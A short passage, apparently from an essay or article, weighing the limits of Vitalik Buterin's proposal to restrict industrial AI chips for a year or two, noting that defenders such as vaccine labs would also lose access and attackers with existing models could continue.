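Buterin does not expect the scheme to last, because he thinks that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The aim is only to give people a year or two to build defenses. But defenders would lose their industrial chips too, and the three bodies could not make an exception for a laboratory working on a vaccine. Attackers who already had a capable model on ordinary computers could keep using it.
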